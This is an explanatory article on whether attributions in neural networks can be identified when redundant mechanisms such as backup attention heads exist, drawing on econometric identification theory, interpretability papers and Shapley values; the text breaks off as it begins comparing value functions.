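# Can attributions be identified when a neural network has redundant internal mechanisms?

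## Attribution and redundancy in neural networks

An attribution is a number or label for how much something contributed to what a neural network did. Researchers can attribute behaviour to a feature of the input, such as one word of a prompt or the income on a loan application. They can also attribute it to a component, which is any internal part they can change separately from the rest, or to a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Attributions to components and circuits are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

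Researchers usually test whether a part of a network matters by removing it and seeing what changes. This works badly when the network is redundant, meaning that more than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour. If one mechanism is removed, another may keep the output the same, so the removed mechanism seems unimportant even if it alone had been producing the behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this among the limits of mechanistic analysis, because a researcher who has found a computation that underlies a behaviour may be unable to tell whether it suffices or is only one of several. Different attributions can then fit the same experiments equally well, leaving it unclear whether any of them is right.

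### How a transformer passes information

Most of the experiments on redundancy in language models concern transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step called normalisation, layer $\ell$ does this:

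$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two modules.

The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. It converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. It then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

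The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

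Because every component adds to the same total, a researcher can (normalisation aside) split a logit into the contributions of each head and MLP. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so removing an early component changes the input to every later one and may change its output. Later components can therefore compensate for the removal without a special mechanism for doing so.

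### What an attribution is about

Indirect object identification, a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), has become the standard test case. Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The first clause introduces two names, and the second repeats one of them as its subject. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance partly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

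All three sorts of attribution apply to this prompt. One can ask how much the second "John" contributed to the logit difference, but the answer depends on what the prompt would have contained in its place. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features, require such a replacement for every word. One can also ask how much a particular head in layer 9 contributed. Or one can propose a circuit, say a couple of dozen heads and the connections between them, and claim that it performs the task. Researchers test this last claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour, a property called faithfulness.

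To ablate a component, an experimenter replaces its activation with another value, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with that of the intact run. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on a different input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of their inputs. They used averages over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats.

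McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the total effect of a component as the change in output when its activation changes and everything after it recomputes. Its direct effect is the change in output when its activation changes but every other component keeps its value from the intact run. With redundancy, the total effect of removing an important component can be much smaller than the direct effect. Otherwise, one would expect it to be at least as large, since the removal may also disrupt later components.

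### Two nodes that do the same job

The smallest network with this problem has a binary input X, two nodes A and B that each copy X, and one output. The output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one node is 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a similar OR gate to show how a removal experiment can miss parts of a circuit.

A second network differs only in B, which copies X when A is 0 and otherwise stays at 0 (B = X AND NOT A). B is therefore inactive while A works and takes over when A is missing. The table shows both networks for X = 1, with ablation to zero.

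| Nodes ablated | Both nodes copy X: A, B | Output | B silent unless A is missing: A, B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact run) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If nodes A and B are redundant, the behaviour survives the removal of either one but not of both. Someone who ablates one node at a time and adds up the results will therefore credit each with zero, even though together they account for the whole output.

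The two output columns are also identical, and they would be for any replacement value, not just zero, because $a$ OR (X AND NOT $a$) equals $a$ OR X for every value $a$ forced on A. Forcing values on B, or on both nodes, also gives matching outputs. The networks differ only in what B does while A is working.

The reverse experiment, a test of sufficiency, finds both nodes, whereas a test of removal finds neither. When X = 0, the output is 0, and switching on either A or B alone changes it to 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 paper on logic gates in circuits, proves more generally that removal cannot recover a complete OR gate. It also proves that the smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness needs only one of the gate's inputs, which can be any of them. In this example, a circuit containing only A or only B meets this standard.

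Philosophers of causation call these two arrangements overdetermination and preemption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the terms to neural networks, using a stock example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, two or more mechanisms are active at once and each would be enough to produce the effect, as when the rocks hit together and either alone would have shattered the bottle. In preemption, one mechanism produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had not, as when Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The network in which both nodes copy X is overdetermined, while in the variant A preempts B.

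Both arrangements defeat the everyday "but for" test of causation, under which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates preemption with a loan applicant, Alice, whose gender settles the refusal before her credit record is considered. Changing her gender alone would not have got her the loan, because the credit check would then have failed. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's remedy is to hold part of the situation at its actual value. The credit check never actually failed, so if we hold that fixed and change her gender, the loan goes through and gender is identified as the cause. In the variant, freezing B at its actual value of 0 and removing A drops the output to 0, which identifies A as the cause. In the overdetermined network, B's actual value is 1, so freezing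 it there and removing A leaves the output at 1, and the method singles out neither node.

B in the variant is a backup component, one that contributes little in the intact run and much more once another component is removed. The term comes from Wang and colleagues, who named such heads in GPT-2 small "backup name mover heads", and Mueller classes them as preemption. McGrath and colleagues write the same idea as a formula, $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input, $x$ normally equals $u$, and $f$ is 0 as long as it does. If something disturbs $x$, $f$ becomes $u$, so setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup this inactive can look the same in the intact run as a component with no role, which makes it hard to find.

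Mueller holds that removing components one at a time would at least find the first cause in preemption. This is true only if the backup restores just part of the output. In the two-node variant, the backup restores all of the output, so removing A has no effect either.

Effects in real networks are a matter of degree. In Mueller's continuous version of overdetermination, two neurons each push a third almost to its maximum, so the second adds little. How often this happens is uncertain. When Mueller wrote, there were already examples of preemption, but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also grants that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share.

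Even those examples may have another explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If the first is removed, the logit falls by only $0.3x$. It looks as if something made up the other $0.7x$, but the later component merely stopped subtracting it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation in general works this way, with the later component already opposing the signal in the intact run, in proportion to its size, and nothing switching on after the ablation. The silent B is therefore best treated as a limiting case, and how closely a given head resembles it has to be tested by experiment.

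### Why networks might contain redundancy

The clearest demonstration of how width affects redundancy comes from image classifiers. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) took trained networks, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a network with 512 such neurons, trained on a standard set of small photographs, about 100 were enough to keep accuracy on the training images close to 100 per cent. Beyond a critical width, the neurons fell into groups that each carried the same information and differed only by independent noise, and the number of groups grew in proportion to the width. This happened only when the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and reached zero error on the training set. These experiments do not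 show whether language models acquire copies in the same way.

Dropout is the more obvious possible cause. This training technique switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so a network that keeps spare copies ought to do better. Wang and colleagues suggested it as the origin of the backup heads in GPT-2, which OpenAI trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They regard the suggestion as disproved, but their result shows only that dropout is not necessary for compensation. It could still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.

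Direct measurements of dropout's effects give mixed results. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of small networks on logic-gate tasks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports almost no effect on its measure of how much of a task a random subset of neurons can support. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that dropout cuts the number of distinct features in toy networks by up to half, and proposes that copies of the remaining features fill the freed capacity. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, suspect that dropout leaves several independent copies of each stored fact. Their evidence is indirect. One method of editing facts worked better on models trained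 without dropout, but a second method showed no difference. They also note that large language models are now mostly trained without dropout, so it cannot be the general explanation, whatever its effect on GPT-2.

The remaining ideas are conjectures about language models. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, a "natural dropout" that would favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda propose that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which many layers refine. On this account, the first head able to do a task does it and marks it as done, and if that head is missing, a later one can do the task instead. In support, they note that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, so these heads are not only backups. As evidence against the idea, they note that some heads with very basic tasks do not seem to have any replacement.

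The two-node networks compute the same function, so a training procedure that scores only outputs favors neither. It also does not penalize a network with A alone. Redundancy is possible wherever a function has many implementations, but how much there is has to be measured case by case. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup after deleting the main circuit for telling animate from inanimate things, and in four models the same search found almost nothing to replace it. That search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

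### What redundancy leaves open

Suppose a researcher ablates A, sees no change, and reports that A contributed nothing. It is unclear whether this claim is about A's total effect or its direct effect. The total effect of removing A is zero in both two-node networks. The direct effect, measured with B frozen at its intact value, is zero when both nodes copy X and one when B is silent. McGrath and colleagues meet the same ambiguity in a real model when they ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a perfectly compensated component could be.

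Even after researchers choose a quantity to estimate, the evidence may not determine its value. If they can force values on the nodes but see only outputs, they cannot learn whether the direct effect of A is zero or one, however many experiments they run, because every such experiment gives the same result in both networks. One recording of B's activation in the intact run would settle the question.

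Without such a recording, the experiments still establish that the output requires at least one of A and B, which is true in both networks. They do not establish that A is responsible or that A is irrelevant.

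## Stating the claim and checking whether the evidence can settle it

Economists faced this problem long before neural network researchers did. They wanted to know how buyers and sellers each respond to price, but they could observe only the prices and quantities the two sides settled on, which many different pairs of responses could produce. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every explanation consistent with the evidence. If it isn't identified, collecting more evidence of the same kind won't settle its value. An experimenter who sees only outputs cannot identify the direct effect of A in the two-node networks. Before anyone runs an experiment on a real network, identification theory can show whether that experiment could settle the claim.

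### Supply, demand and rainfall

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considers the market for a single good. Buyers want less of it as the price $p$ rises and sellers offer more, both along straight lines, and the quantity traded, $q$, lies where the lines cross. The slopes stay the same, but each line shifts from one period to the next for reasons nobody observes. With invented numbers, the market might be

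$$q = 10 - p + u \ \text{ (demand)}, \qquad q = p + v \ \text{ (supply)}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the unobserved shifts and average zero. A researcher who has recorded many prices and quantities wants the slope of the demand line, which is −1.

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand, then mixes them again in the proportions two fifths and three fifths and presents that as supply:

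$$q = \tfrac{20}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}p + u', \qquad q = 4 + \tfrac{1}{5}p + v'$$

The new shifts $u'$ and $v'$ are mixtures of the old ones, so they also average zero. Any price and quantity that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false ones, and the false demand line still slopes down and the false supply line still slopes up. The same data therefore fit a market where buyers buy one unit less for each unit increase in price and a market where they buy a third of a unit less. Other mixtures give every other pair of slopes. More observations would not help, because each would fit all of these pairs.

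Suppose that rainfall, $r$, affects the harvest but not what buyers want, so supply becomes $q = p + r + v$. The prankster can no longer fake the demand line, because any mixture that includes the supply equation also includes rainfall. An extra unit of rain lowers the price by half a unit and raises the quantity by half a unit. Rain doesn't move the demand line, so the ratio of these changes is the line's slope, −1. If the slope were −1/3, the same fall in price would raise the quantity by only a sixth of a unit. The supply line remains unidentified because nothing in this market shifts demand alone.

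This works only if rain affects supply and is unrelated to the unobserved shifts. Koopmans stresses that all such inference depends on the assumptions being right. In the survey *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) credits the economist Philip Wright with an early warning. In 1915, Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve that shifts in demand had traced out.

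Evidence can also identify only part of an equation. In another example from Koopmans, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. Mixing the supply equation into the demand equation changes the price slope but scales both income effects by the same factor, so the evidence identifies the ratio of the income effects but not the price slope.

### Two identical regressors

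Redundancy has a closer analogue in regression, which estimates how much each of several variables adds to an outcome. Suppose that $y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + e$, where $e$ is noise, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every observation. The equation reduces to $y = (b_1 + b_2)x_1 + e$, so only the sum of the coefficients is identified. If $y$ rises by 5 on average when both variables rise by 1, the coefficients could be 5 and 0, 0 and 5, 2.5 and 2.5, or 100 and −95.

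Some statistical software handles duplicate columns by dropping one and reporting a coefficient of 5 for the other, with a small margin of error if the sample is large. That margin measures uncertainty about the sum of the two coefficients. More data shrinks the margin, but the split between the two columns remains just as arbitrary.

More data helps if the columns are similar but not identical. The variance of the estimate of $b_1$ is proportional to $1/[n(1-\rho^2)]$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the columns. With a correlation of 0.99, a researcher needs about fifty times as many observations as with uncorrelated columns to reach the same precision, and with a correlation of 1, no number of observations is enough.

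An experiment can separate the effects of even perfect duplicates if the experimenter can raise $x_1$ by one unit while holding $x_2$ fixed. The outcome then rises by $b_1$. In the original data, $x_1$ never changes without $x_2$, so no analysis of those data can recover how the effect is split between them.

Dependent inputs cause a related difficulty even when they are not duplicates. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) considers a signal that is the sum of one function of $x_1$ and another of $x_2$. It proves that when the inputs are dependent, averaging the signal at each value of $x_1$ does not isolate the first function, because the average also includes whatever part of the second function $x_1$ can predict. The researcher has to add a convention to split the signal uniquely between the inputs.

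### Identification in general

Koopmans calls a complete account of the market a structure, which consists of both lines, with numbers for their slopes and levels, and the probabilities of the unobserved shifts. A model is the set of structures the researcher is prepared to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything the researcher can observe. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures within the model.

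Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, extend this definition to problems without any probabilities, which suits a network that gives the same output every time it receives the same input. They begin with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible situations. For each situation $S$, $\lambda(S)$ is what the researcher would know if $S$ were true, and $\theta(S)$ is the value of the estimand, the quantity the researcher wants. Once the researcher has observed $\ell$, the values still possible are

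$$H = \{\theta(S) : S \in \mathcal{S},\ \lambda(S) = \ell\}$$

This is the identified set. If it has one member, the estimand is point identified, which is what people usually mean by "identified". If it has several but excludes some values, Lewbel calls the estimand set identified. For the duplicate columns, the identified set for $b_1$ is the entire number line. Assuming that neither coefficient is negative shrinks it to the range from 0 to 5, without any new evidence.

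When Koopmans asks whether a slope is identified, he assumes the researcher already knows the exact probabilities that unlimited data would reveal, so sample size does not appear in the definition. He makes this assumption to distinguish errors caused by a finite sample from limits that would remain with an infinite one.

Lewbel uses the term weak identification for quantities that are identified, but only just. If rain barely affects the harvest, it still identifies the slope of demand, but estimates will be poor and the usual formulas for their margins of error will be misleading. This problem fades with more data, so the same quantity may be weakly identified with 100 observations and strongly identified with 1,000.

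A normalisation is a restriction that picks one member of an equivalence class by convention. In one of Lewbel's examples, an outcome depends on a weighted sum of several variables through some unknown function. Doubling all the weights and adjusting the function to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so a researcher can choose any scale for the weights. Lewbel calls a normalisation free if it does not affect any quantity of interest. Fixing the scale is free if the researcher wants only predictions, but not if the weighted sum stands for the dollars someone would pay for a product, because then the scale has a meaning and an arbitrary choice will usually be wrong.

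### From markets to networks

Each of these terms has a counterpart in the study of a network.

| Term | In the market | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (one complete account) | Two lines with given slopes and levels, and the probabilities of their shifts | One explanation, such as a particular circuit |
| Model (all accounts under consideration) | Every pair of straight lines with demand falling and supply rising | Every explanation of a permitted form, such as all subsets of the attention heads |
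| Evidence | Prices, quantities and rainfall | Outputs of the permitted runs and interventions, and any recorded activations |
| Estimand | Slope of the demand line | Direct effect of one head |
| Restriction | Rain does not affect demand | The circuit is as small as possible |

In the two-node networks, an experimenter can set X to 0 or 1 and can leave each node alone, force it to 0, or force it to 1. These choices give 18 possible runs, which are all the evidence of this kind that exists, and they have no sampling error. For X = 1, the runs identify the total effect of removing A, but both 0 and 1 remain in the identified set for its direct effect.

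Weak identification has a counterpart too. Suppose two heads do the same thing except on one prompt in a thousand. A researcher who tries 100 random prompts will miss the difference about nine times out of ten, but 10,000 prompts will almost certainly reveal it. Testing more prompts helps here, but it would not help with the two-node networks.

Transformers also have an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling an attention head's value vectors and halving the matrix that multiplies their average doesn't change what the head adds to the residual stream. The size of a head's value vectors is therefore meaningless by itself, though its contribution to a logit is meaningful. Giving A and B half the credit each is also a convention, but it is misleading if someone uses it to predict what happens when A is removed. They would expect the output to fall by half, but it will not change.

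### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this idea into a framework for interpretability. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had used a standard analysis that made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

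Interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations for networks whose weights are random. The paper tests this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations were much better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive. But they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

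A comparison with random networks exposes this kind of mistake, but it does not help with redundancy, because A and B both carry the signal. The paper therefore distinguishes non-identification, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well, from noisy estimates, explanations that all fit badly, and measurements of something other than what the researcher claims. It treats non-identification as the deepest of these problems.

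In the framework, an explanation is a simplified model of the network that people can use to answer questions about it. The researcher first chooses the questions, or queries, such as what the output would be if a certain head's activation were zero, and gives each a weight, written $\mu$. The researcher also chooses a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

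$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$ for the network $\mathfrak{C}$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness fits this pattern. The admissible explanations are subsets of the network, the query is what happens when everything outside the subset is ablated, and the error is the distance between two sets of output probabilities. If even the lowest error is high, no admissible explanation is adequate. If the lowest error is low but several explanations share it, the paper recommends reporting all of them as an equivalence class.

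The paper allows the choice of queries, explanations and error measure to vary with the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to predict behaviour on new prompts needs different queries from someone who wants to edit the network. But once the researcher has made these choices, which explanation does best is a fact about the network.

### Two sufficient pathways

The paper applies the framework to a network in which A and B both copy X and the output is A OR B. X is 1 with probability $p$. The four admissible explanations are the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} and the empty circuit. Each predicts the output by holding every node outside the circuit at 0.

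Suppose the only query is the output of an ordinary run. The circuit {A} holds B at 0 and outputs A, which equals X. The circuit {B} outputs B, which also equals X, and {A, B} is the full network. All three are perfectly faithful. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong with probability $p$. The task is not identifiable because three explanations tie for the lowest error.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here this preference eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that contains both working nodes, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. The paper proves that no other preference will break the tie unless it treats A and B differently from the start. Swapping the names of A and B gives the same network, so whatever counts in favour of one circuit counts equally in favour of the other. Two mechanisms in a real network would rarely be this symmetric, and some rule, such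 as choosing the earlier layer, would usually select one of them. That would not make the selected mechanism any more responsible for the behaviour.

The paper then adds queries in which the experimenter forces one node to 0 or 1. This can change a circuit's prediction only if the circuit contains that node, because a circuit that omits the node keeps it at 0. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction.

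| Query | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | X | X | X | X |
| A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| A forced to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B forced to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| B forced to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever X is, but the circuit {B} predicts X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so {A, B} is the only explanation left. If the five queries have equal weight, {A} and {B} each have an average error of 0.2 for any $p$, and {A, B} has zero error.

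The paper's proof relies on forcing nodes to 1, but forcing them to 0 works too. Forcing A to 0 is the ablation that seemed to show that A contributes nothing. If the circuit were {A}, removing A should make the output fall to 0, but it does not. The ablation is therefore good evidence against the claim that A alone produces the output, even though it can't be used to measure A's share.

Adding queries can shrink the equivalence class but never enlarge it, as long as at least one admissible explanation answers all of them exactly. An explanation must answer every query exactly to belong to the class, so any explanation that fits the larger set of queries also fits the smaller one. For the same reason, removing queries cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

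Real circuits seldom match the network exactly, and the guarantee doesn't hold when they don't. Suppose one circuit has an error of 0.1 on a query and another has an error of 0.2, so the first is the unique best. If we add an equally weighted query on which the errors are reversed, both circuits average 0.15 and the class of best circuits grows from one member to two. Researchers who compare approximate circuits therefore cannot assume that adding queries will leave fewer candidates.

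Shortening the list of admissible explanations also produces uniqueness. A researcher who considers only {A} and the empty circuit will find that {A} is the unique best explanation of the ordinary run, but only because the list excludes its rivals. The paper recommends that researchers report such restrictions as assumptions.

Lengthening the list of admissible explanations has the opposite effect. The network in which B is inactive unless A is missing gives the same outputs for all five queries, so the calculation selects {A, B} there as well. If the admissible explanations also describe how B responds to A, two of them fit perfectly, one for each way of wiring B. The five queries identify which nodes belong in the explanation, but not whether B is active in an intact run. A sixth query about B's activation in that run would distinguish the two explanations.

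We can easily see which queries to add when there are two nodes and we know the wiring. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate in only some contexts, and the paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. Ties also occur outside toy examples. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models and finds that alternatives are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

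### Stating a claim in three parts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that whenever researchers make a claim about a network's internals, they should specify the estimand, the intervention class (the manipulations needed to measure the estimand), and the equivalence class (the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart).

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small supplies the name in Wang and colleagues' sentences. This could mean that one can read the name from the head's activation, that changing the activation changes the answer, or that nothing else in the network could supply the name. In a three-part version of the claim, the estimand could be the head's average direct effect on the logit difference over those sentences. The interventions would replace the activations of single heads with the averages that Wang and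 colleagues used. The equivalence class would contain every account that agrees with the results, including accounts in which a second head would supply the name if the first were missing. The researcher would then be committed to a value for the effect, but not to whether a backup exists.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request, to show that what the evidence supports depends on the estimand. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may have no effect on whether the model refuses. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also produce it. Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims in a sample of interpretability papers could be read as stronger than their evidence.

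They compare the equivalence class to a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at, weighing or handling them, but a magnet separates them at once. What a researcher can identify in a network likewise depends on the interactions available. The researcher also does not always need to narrow the class to one member. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires locating individual elements of the model's representation, but classifying inputs into two groups only requires knowing the representation up to an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate or shift the space but keeps two groups separable by a flat boundary.

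Joshi and colleagues seem too strict about what interventions can show. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: what correlates with what, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They place claims of necessity on the top rung and hold that evidence from interventions cannot establish them. But a network without randomness gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt, so an experimenter can learn what would have happened without a certain head by rerunning the prompt with that head ablated. The experimenter must still decide what else to hold fixed, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and the rerun cannot show that no other component could do the same job. Their warning applies more strongly to concepts such as honesty, where it is unclear which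 activations one would have to change.

### What is left to identify when the weights are known

Koopmans could not observe what buyers and sellers were thinking, but a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and run any experiment. One could therefore object that nothing is left to identify.

For many quantities this is correct. Basse and Bojinov prove that an estimand is identified if it is a function of what the researcher knows. Given the weights, a prompt and an exact description of an intervention, anyone can in principle compute the output. The total and direct effects of ablating a particular head on that prompt, with a stated replacement value, are therefore identified. Computing them for every prompt of interest may take a lot of computation, but that is a problem of estimation. Even the two-node networks are easy to tell apart once we can read the formula for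 B. They were equivalent only for someone who had to judge by outputs, such as an outside auditor without access to the weights.

"A is the seat of the mechanism" is a different sort of claim, because it does not describe an intervention. Two people can agree on every formula in the network where both nodes copy X, and hence on the result of every possible experiment, and still disagree about whether A, B or the pair is responsible. They have nothing left to discover about the network, but they still need to define "responsible". If it means that the output would fail without A, then A is not responsible. If it means that A would be enough alone, or that A carries the signal in the intact run, then A is responsible, and so is B. The weights determine the answer under each definition, but not which definition to use.

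Joshi and colleagues find the same gap in activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces some activations with others and observes the output. If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, the experiment identifies the size of that change. Researchers often then call the set "the mechanism", which implies that nothing else would produce the behaviour. To support that claim, they would have to define what counts as a mechanism and rule out the alternatives.

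*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute the view that a network carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone has defined "mechanism" well, but points out that defenders of this view still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Complete access to the weights does not guarantee such evidence, because several circuits can carry out the same algorithm and one circuit can fit several descriptions of what it computes.

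Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by changing the estimand to whether two networks share an algorithm, regardless of which algorithm it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an algorithm, they generate variants of each that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether the internal representations of one network's variants can be distinguished from those of the other's.

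They tried the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made a family of 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two families are indistinguishable, the sorting families averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting families. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

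Sun and Toneva had no hand-written solutions for pretrained language models, so they made the variants by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit for indirect object identification. If those studies missed a backup component, the method would treat changes to it as irrelevant to the algorithm. Whether two networks count as equivalent therefore still depends on how well researchers have searched for redundancy.

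## Choosing how missing input features are filled in: conditional or interventional Shapley values

Even a researcher who knows every weight of a network must decide what to put in place of something removed before computing the effect of removing it. This problem already arises with input features. In Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one of the first two names always repeats, so the rest of the prompt allows only Mary or John in place of the second "John". Drawing a name from the whole data set instead could produce "Peter gave a drink to", which would not appear after Mary and John in any of the original sentences.

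Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about which kind of replacement is right. Most of the debate concerns tabular data, such as loan applications, and redundancy among a model's inputs rather than among its internal components. The mathematics is simpler in that setting, but the same difficulty arises with internal components.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a group $S$ would earn without the others. Player $i$ receives

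$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join. The Shapley value is what a player receives on average over all possible orders. If Ann alone would earn 60, Bob alone 20 and the two together 100, Ann adds 60 when she joins first and 80 when she joins second. Her share is therefore 70, and Bob's is 30.

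This is the only rule with four properties, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the team's total earnings, less whatever an empty team would earn.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything to any group receives nothing.
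- Linearity: if the payoffs of one game are the sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two, and multiplying all payoffs by a number multiplies the shares by it.

To explain the output of a model $f$ for an input $x$, researchers treat the features as players and the output as their earnings. The value of the full team is $f(x)$, and the value of the empty team is usually the model's average output. The model alone does not determine the values of the groups in between, because a model with ten inputs, for example, cannot run on only three of them. Researchers therefore have to choose a value function, the rule that gives $v(S)$ for every group of features $S$.

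Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique answer only after the value function $v$ has been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, collected the value functions in use and found that they give very different attributions, so the theorem cannot justify choosing any one of these functions. They also point out that the theorem's four properties hold for $v$ but not necessarily for the model $f$. For example, a feature that the model never uses can still contribute to $v$.

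### Two value functions

Write $x_S$ for the values that the features in $S$ have in the input under explanation, $X$ for a randomly drawn data point, and $\bar{S}$ for the features outside $S$. The two main value functions are

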